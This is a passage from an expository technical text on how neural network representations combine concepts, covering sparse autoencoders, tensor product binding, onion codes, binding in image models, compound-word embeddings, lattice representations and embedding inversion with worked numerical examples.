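Working with products has costs for anyone who wants to rebuild $x$ itself. The vectors $x$ and $-x$ give the same matrix, so the sign is lost. Sums also become more complicated. If $x = u + v$, then

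$$xx^{\top} = uu^{\top} + vv^{\top} + (uv^{\top} + vu^{\top})$$

The last term appears only when both concepts are present. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, so a state that is a simple sum can still have a complicated matrix.

The Spatial-SAE of Mencattini and colleagues deals with the fragmentation across neighbouring image patches described earlier. In probabilistic terms, an ordinary SAE assumes that the patches choose their concepts independently, although in DINOv2 a patch's true neighbours predict its state better than random patches from the same picture do. Spatial-SAE splits the coefficients into a smooth part $S$, which should agree between neighbours, and a local part $R$, which should differ, and rebuilds the states of all the patches as

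$$\hat{H} = (S + R)D$$

On artificial data with known concepts, this method improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. It keeps a concept together across space, but it wouldn't join the seven days of the week into a circle, because each atom is still one direction. Mencattini and colleagues also identify a cause of fragmentation that their method doesn't address. When the number of active atoms is fixed, the dictionary that rebuilds states best may have atoms that mix pieces of several concepts.

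All of these proposals still add things up, but they add different things:

| Method | What it adds | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Rays, meaning single directions with non-negative coefficients | The state |
| Additive mixture of manifolds | One point from each of a few curves or surfaces | The state |
| Grouped dictionary | One vector from each of a few subspaces | The state |
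| Separate blocks of points | One weighted average from each of a few blocks | The state |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Symmetric matrices | The products of the state's coordinates |
| Spatial-SAE | Rays, with coefficients that depend on neighbouring patches | The states of all patches in a picture |

For rebuilding a state, the grouped dictionary is the smallest change from the ordinary additive model. The additive mixture of manifolds is more exact because it also rules out the meaningless points between values. Both still assume that the circle of days has the same shape and position whatever else the input contains.

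## Handling concepts that change each other's contribution

Additive reconstruction assumes that a concept adds the same vector to a state whatever else is present. Under this assumption, "the cat is on the person" and "the person is on the cat" get the same reconstruction, because both contain the concepts cat, person and on. No readout can recover from that sum who is on top. To keep this information, the state must also encode which attribute or role belongs to which object, which is called binding.

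### The tensor product

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a code that solves this problem. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example of the fraction 3/7, where the fillers 3 and 7 have the roles of numerator and denominator. Each filler and role has its own vector. To bind a pair, we multiply each coordinate of the filler's vector by each coordinate of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. We then add the matrices for all the pairs to represent the whole structure.

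Let cat be $(1, 2)$, person $(3, 1)$, top $(1, 1)$ and bottom $(1, -1)$. For "cat on person", the two bound pairs and their sum are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cat, top}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{person, bottom}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and for "person on cat" the same steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

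The first column is $(4, 3)$ in both states, which is cat plus person. The second column changes sign depending on who is on top. A plain sum gives both sentences the same vector, which is at best the average of the two states, with zeros in the second column. That average has a cosine of 0.91 with each true state but contains no information about who is on top.

Multiplying the matrix by the top vector and dividing by that vector's squared length gives what is on top. For "cat on person", this is $(2, 4)/2 = (1, 2)$, which is cat. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that recovery is perfect when the role vectors are orthogonal. Other independent roles also work, but reading them requires a different vector. With top at $(1, 0)$ and bottom at $(0.6, 0.8)$, multiplying by top gives cat plus 0.6 of person, while multiplying by $(1, -0.75)$ gives cat alone. Contributions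 and readouts differ here for the same reason as they did for French and formality.

This code is linear in bound pairs, so the state fits the additive model if we count each pair as a concept. "Cat on top", for example, always adds the same four numbers, whatever is underneath. The code isn't linear in the original concepts, because the contribution of "cat" depends on the cat's position. It is $(1, 1, 2, 2)$ on top and $(1, -1, 2, -2)$ below, and these two vectors are orthogonal.

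*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues against replacing the multiplication with a learned direction for every pair, because this takes far too many concepts for natural language and doesn't capture how they are related. With 10,000 words and 10 grammatical roles, there would be 100,000 unrelated directions, whereas a tensor product needs only 10,010 vectors. The tensor product also predicts the vector for a pair that never occurred in the data. Lee and colleagues' probes for OthelloGPT likewise use one vector for each square as a role and one for each colour as a filler, instead of a separate direction for every colour on every square.

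The matrix can get large, because its number of entries is the filler's dimensions times the role's. Word vectors with 768 dimensions and 10 independent roles need 7,680 entries. If a whole scene can fill a role, as in "the child thinks the cat is on the person", that number is multiplied by 10 again. A network with a narrower state has to compress the matrix. If it does this with a linear map, the compressed pairs still add, but they are in superposition and can be recovered only when few are present.

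### Tensor products in recurrent networks

The early evidence that networks learn such codes comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single state. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to encode up to six digits in a state and then reproduce them. They chose a set of roles, such as position from the left, and fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a final matrix to rebuild the states as closely as possible. Then they gave the rebuilt states to the original decoder.

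For a network that read from left to right, the decoder reproduced over 99% of the sequences when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends. It reproduced 87% with positions counted from the left and 11% with positions counted from the right. For networks that read the digits in a tree structure, only tree positions worked as roles. For networks that read in both directions, which were also worse at the original task, no set of roles worked well.

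These results are good evidence that the states are sums of digit-position pairs, but weaker evidence that the pairs are built from shared digit and position vectors. This is because the final matrix can give each pair any vector if the digit vectors are linearly independent and the position vectors are too. A stricter test would leave some pairs out of the fit and predict them.

For four sentence encoders of the time, however, giving every word the same role, which makes the tensor product a plain sum, rebuilt the states almost as well as giving words different roles. The relative squared error for InferSent, for example, was 0.19 with a single role and 0.16 with the best alternative. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the states were a bag of words plus some incomplete information about structure. That information mattered for judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the encoder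 SPINN's states were rebuilt with tree roles, a classifier for this task gave the same answer for the rebuilt and original states 76% of the time, compared with 58% when they were rebuilt with a single role.

### Onion codes

A network can also mark a token's position by the length of the token's vector. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. In the smallest networks, a token's vector had the same direction at every position but was shorter the later the token came in the sequence.

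Suppose token $a$ is $(1, 0)$, token $b$ is $(0, 1)$, and the three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence $a, b, a$ then has the state

$$1\,(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) + 0.01\,(1, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The largest part of this state is $a$. Subtracting $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.01, 0.1)$, in which $b$ is largest. Subtracting $(0, 0.1)$ then leaves the final $a$. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

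The experiments tested which code each network used by making edits to its state that were meant to change one or more tokens. The linear edits replaced a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Size of state | One subspace per position | One per neighbouring pair | Onion |
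|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 symbol-position pairs to distinguish, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions. The larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. Onion edits still worked in those networks, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the code the edit is based on.

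Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The code contradicts the idea that every position has its own subspace, but it is consistent with additive reconstruction. Each token at each position still adds a fixed vector, and the state is the sum of those vectors, like a tensor product in which the roles are scales. But a linear readout fails. In the example, no single threshold on a weighted sum can identify the third token, because its contribution is like the last digit of a number. A standard non-linear probe also failed, while a probe designed to remove the code's layers one at a time decoded the tokens with 98% accuracy.

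Nobody has shown that large language models use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues studied only one kind of recurrent network, and they note that the code suits reading a sequence in order but not looking up an arbitrary item.

### Binding in image models

Researchers long thought that CLIP treats a picture as a bag of concepts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures of two objects, each paired with the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Across three artificial datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

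The embeddings nevertheless encoded which attribute belonged to which object. Linear probes for the attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube, were right for 95% to 99% of image embeddings and 99% to 100% of text embeddings, on attribute-object pairs left out of their training. If CLIP had only listed the attributes present, a probe could have done little better than guess between the two attributes, which gives about 50% accuracy. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders only to list attributes, and probes on those reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so even these encoders kept some of this information. With more objects in the picture, accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings fell to around 60%.

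CLIP's image and text embeddings encode the binding in different directions. Multiplying the text embeddings by a single trained matrix raised caption-matching accuracy from 58% to 95% on one of the datasets, without changing CLIP. The gains on photographs were smaller, for example from 62% to 74% on a test with swapped words. Because of this difference in directions, methods such as SpLiCE, which rebuild image embeddings from text embeddings, probably leave much of the binding in the residual.

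Crowded scenes are harder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made pictures that each contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes, and measured how much a state reveals about which ones are present:

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the list of objects before seeing the state $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H(O \mid Z)$ is estimated from the errors of trained probes, so a weak probe makes it too high and the difference $H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$ too low. The table shows the results for DINOv2. Its last column excludes information that follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present.

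| State and probe | Share of object information recovered | Beyond colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 14% | 1% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 45% | 38% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 49% | 42% |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 92% | 94% |

A quadratic probe can multiply coordinates of the state. Huang and colleagues kept most of the gain when they built each object's probe from one part for its colour and one for its shape, and took the dot product of the two projections. So the model's summary vector contains a good deal of information about binding, but a linear probe can recover almost none of it.

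A tensor product with changing roles would behave this way. Suppose each object gets a tag, perhaps from its location, and the state stores the tag once with the object's colour and once with its shape. If the tags are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, "red" and "square" have the same tag in a picture of a red square and a blue circle, but different tags in a picture of a red circle and a blue square. The dot product of their tags is therefore 1 in the first picture and 0 in the second. Swapping the tags gives each picture a second possible state, and the two states for the first picture add up to the same vector as the two for the second. So although every state is an exact sum of feature-tag pairs, no single linear readout can tell the pictures apart under both tag assignments, for the same reason that it couldn't read black and white discs in OthelloGPT.

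Language models may also store tags that link items in a text. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the prevailing view is that a model retrieves an item from a group by the group's position in the text. In "the cup is in the box and the key is in the drawer", the key and the drawer form the second group. The paper proposes two further mechanisms, a lexical one that retrieves the item from the group containing the word in the question, and a reflexive one that uses a pointer from an item back to itself. Copying such a pointer into a text that doesn't contain the item has no useful effect. A state built only from "key" and "drawer" would leave out the position or pointer that joins them, and a vector that works in one text might not work in another.

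### Six rules for compound words

Two-word compounds are a simpler test of whether the contribution of one word depends on the other. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, used 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", and embeddings from Google, Mistral, OpenAI and the older BERT. They compared six ways of predicting the compound's embedding from $u$ and $v$, the embeddings of its first and second words:

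- Addition is $u + v$, and weighted addition is $\alpha u + \beta v$.
- Multiplication takes the product of each pair of matching coordinates.
- Dilation, $(u \cdot u)\,v + (\lambda - 1)(u \cdot v)\,u$, stretches one vector towards the other.
- Ridge regression learns a linear map from both embeddings to the compound's, with a penalty on large weights.
- A small neural network learns a non-linear map.

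The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings.

| Rule | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

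Ridge regression scored highest, although a neural network tied with it on BERT's embeddings. For the three newer models, ridge regression's average cosine was 0.868, compared with 0.772 for plain addition. As in the sentence tests, BERT's high cosines mostly reflect how similar all its embeddings are. Addition scored about 0.82 for the newer models and 0.29 for BERT on a measure of how far the cosines stand out from those of random pairs, where the maximum is 1.

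The winning rule, a linear map from both embeddings, does not let the words interact. It has the form $Au + Bv + c$, so each word adds a vector that depends only on the word and whether it comes first or second. In effect, the matrices $A$ and $B$ bind each word to its role. Dilation does let the words interact, but its fitted values make it close to addition. For Google's embeddings $\lambda$ was 3.11, so if the vectors have length 1, the first word gets a weight of 2.11 times the cosine between the two words. This weight is 1, as in plain addition, when the cosine is about 0.47.

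The size of ridge regression's lead is less certain. Nagar and colleagues describe a separate test set only for the neural network. For OpenAI's embeddings, ridge regression had 6,144 input numbers and fewer than 9,000 compounds to fit, so if they scored it on the compounds used to fit it, some of its lead would come from overfitting. The constant $c$ also raises the cosine by supplying whatever all the compounds share.

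Addition worked just as well on invented compounds such as "zoodough", with a cosine of 0.862 for Mistral. Nagar and colleagues infer that additivity comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. But training could also explain the result, since a trained model can apply what it has learned to a new word, and an embedding model may first split "zoodough" into "zoo" and "dough". Testing the claim would require an untrained copy of the model.

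Addition should fail for idiomatic compounds such as "bluetooth", whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. The study doesn't score these compounds separately, but it correlates addition's cosine for each compound with people's ratings of how predictable its meaning is. The correlations were 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT. Addition therefore tends to do worse on idioms in the newer models, but predictability accounts for at most 8% of the variation in the cosine. This relationship is much weaker than Nagar and colleagues suggest when they conclude that transparent compounds are similar to the sum of their parts and opaque ones aren't.

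### Intersecting regions instead of adding vectors

Concepts can also combine without addition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats an attribute as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. An object with embedding $v$ has attribute $m$ if $v \cdot d_m \ge \tau_m$, where $d_m$ is the attribute's direction and $\tau_m$ is a threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. For example, "bird of prey" is the overlap of the half-spaces for flying and hunting.

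The rest of the structure comes from Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs each set of attributes with the set of objects that have all of them. These pairs, called concepts, are ordered from specific to general. Any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. An ordering with these properties is a lattice. Xiong proved that attributes with directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But any table of objects and attributes produces one, so we can't learn much about language models from this result alone.

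Suppose that, in two dimensions, a positive first coordinate means an animal flies and a positive second coordinate means it hunts, with a dove at $(2, -1)$, a wolf at $(-1, 2)$ and an eagle at $(3, 2)$. Only the eagle is in the overlap of the two regions. Adding the dove and the wolf gives $(1, 1)$, which is also in the overlap, although neither animal is a bird of prey. Intersecting the regions avoids this mistake, and it allows "flying" to add different amounts to different animals as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary. But it can't rebuild a state, because the overlap contains infinitely many points. It also doesn't solve binding, since "cat on person" and "person on cat" have the same attributes.

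Xiong tested the idea on five groups of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, with attributes labelled by GPT-4o. For animals in Gemma-7B, the half-spaces predicted which attributes each animal had with an F1 score of 83%, compared with 50% for a baseline using averages and 45% for a random one. Events and mental concepts scored between 70% and 75%. Comparing attribute scores also predicted which concepts fall under which others, with an F1 of up to 77%. Errors build up when a concept has many attributes. If five independent predictions were each right 83% of the time, all five would be right only 39% of the time.

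The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's definition requires the meet of "bird" and "predator" to have the attributes of both, but the tests use a formula that takes the smaller of the two scores for each attribute. If "bird" scores 1 for flying and 0 for hunting, and "predator" the reverse, the formula gives 0 for both, but a bird of prey should score 1 for both. The examples also look wrong. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" came out as "pony", "mare" and "foal", none of which is a zebra. The method beat its baselines at ranking the right answers, but that doesn't show the embeddings support intersection as defined.

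### Telling an interaction from other errors

A large residual can come from an interaction, but also from a concept missing from the list, a wrong label or two concepts that nearly always occur together. Adding product terms to the additive model is a direct way to look for interactions:

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, e_{ij} + r$$

The vector $e_{ij}$ is what concepts $i$ and $j$ add only when both are present. With yes-or-no concepts, we can estimate it from four averages: both present, minus each one alone, plus neither. In the unbalanced French data this gives

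$$(4, 2) - (2, 0) - (2, 2) + (0, 0) = (0, 0)$$

so there is no interaction, however often formality and French occur together. For the grid with the red square it gives $(0, 0, 4)$, which is the hidden third coordinate.

Product terms always improve the fit, and with only four coloured shapes they make it perfect, so we have to test them on held-out data. If the shapes also vary in size, we can fit the red-square term on red squares of nine sizes and predict the tenth. If the term improves that prediction, red squares share something that red and square don't explain separately. If the fit includes no red squares, the data can't determine their product term. A tensor product can still predict them because it builds each pair from vectors estimated on other pairs, so withholding whole pairs tests whether the interaction has that structure.

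The pattern of residuals helps identify the other causes:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | All inputs with a given pair have a similar residual | Add a product term and predict held-out inputs |
| Missing concept | Inputs with the same labels have different residuals | Label the suspected concept and refit |
| Wrong label | A few residuals look like one concept direction minus another | Correct those labels and refit |
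| Correlated pair | Residuals are small, but the directions change from sample to sample | Add inputs with only one of the two concepts |

An error tied to one combination of concepts doesn't always mean that those concepts interact. If every red square in a collection of photographs was outdoors, a missing "outdoors" concept would look exactly like an interaction between red and square, and the product term would pass a test on held-out photographs from the same collection. Telling the two explanations apart would require photographs of red squares indoors. Labelling mistakes can also produce this kind of error, for example when labellers always call orange squares red.

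Comparing a linear readout with a non-linear one tests how information can be decoded, not whether the state is a sum. In Huang and colleagues' results, the jump from the linear to the quadratic probe shows that products of coordinates carry most of the recoverable binding, and the small further gain from a deep network suggests that more complex terms add little. But such a gap doesn't prove that the state isn't a sum, because onion codes and the tagged features above are exact sums that a linear readout can't decode. Conversely, a linear readout identifies shape perfectly in the red-square grid even though the states contain an interaction. When even a flexible readout fails, the label may be wrong, the information may be absent, or, as the onion code shows, the information may need a different kind of decoder.

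### Recovering text from an embedding

Work on privacy gives another way to see what an embedding contains. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which tries to reconstruct a text from its embedding alone, in a paper called *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) later set out to reproduce the work, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extended the method to newer commercial models. It uses two language models of 220 million parameters each:

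1. The first model turns the target embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The original embedding model encodes the guess.
3. The second model receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the cosine between the two embeddings stops improving.

Vec2Text resembles the iterative solvers for sparse dictionaries, but it makes its reconstruction by encoding an actual sentence instead of adding atoms. The reconstruction therefore already includes any interaction between the words, without a separate direction for it. In the tensor product example, if the target is "cat on person" and the guess is "person on cat", the two states have a cosine of 0.67, and swapping "person" and "cat" in the guess raises it to 1. A plain sum gives the same vector for both guesses, so it can't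 be used to choose between them.

An embedding can thus contain the order and binding of the words even when a sum of the word concepts can't supply them. A sum of bound pairs could also hold this information, so successful recovery doesn't show what form it takes. The language models also favor likely sentences and can fill in words that the embedding doesn't determine. This matters even more for *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), whose correction model works only from earlier guesses, without the target embedding or the encoder. Unlikely sentences, such as those with a person on a cat, make a fairer test.

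The same method could check a rebuilt embedding. If Vec2Text recovers "the cat is on the person" from the original embedding but gets the order wrong about half the time from the additive reconstruction, the sum has probably lost the binding, even if its cosine with the original is above 0.9. As with SAE errors, the check should also include adding other errors of the same length to the original, because any error of that size might confuse the decoder.
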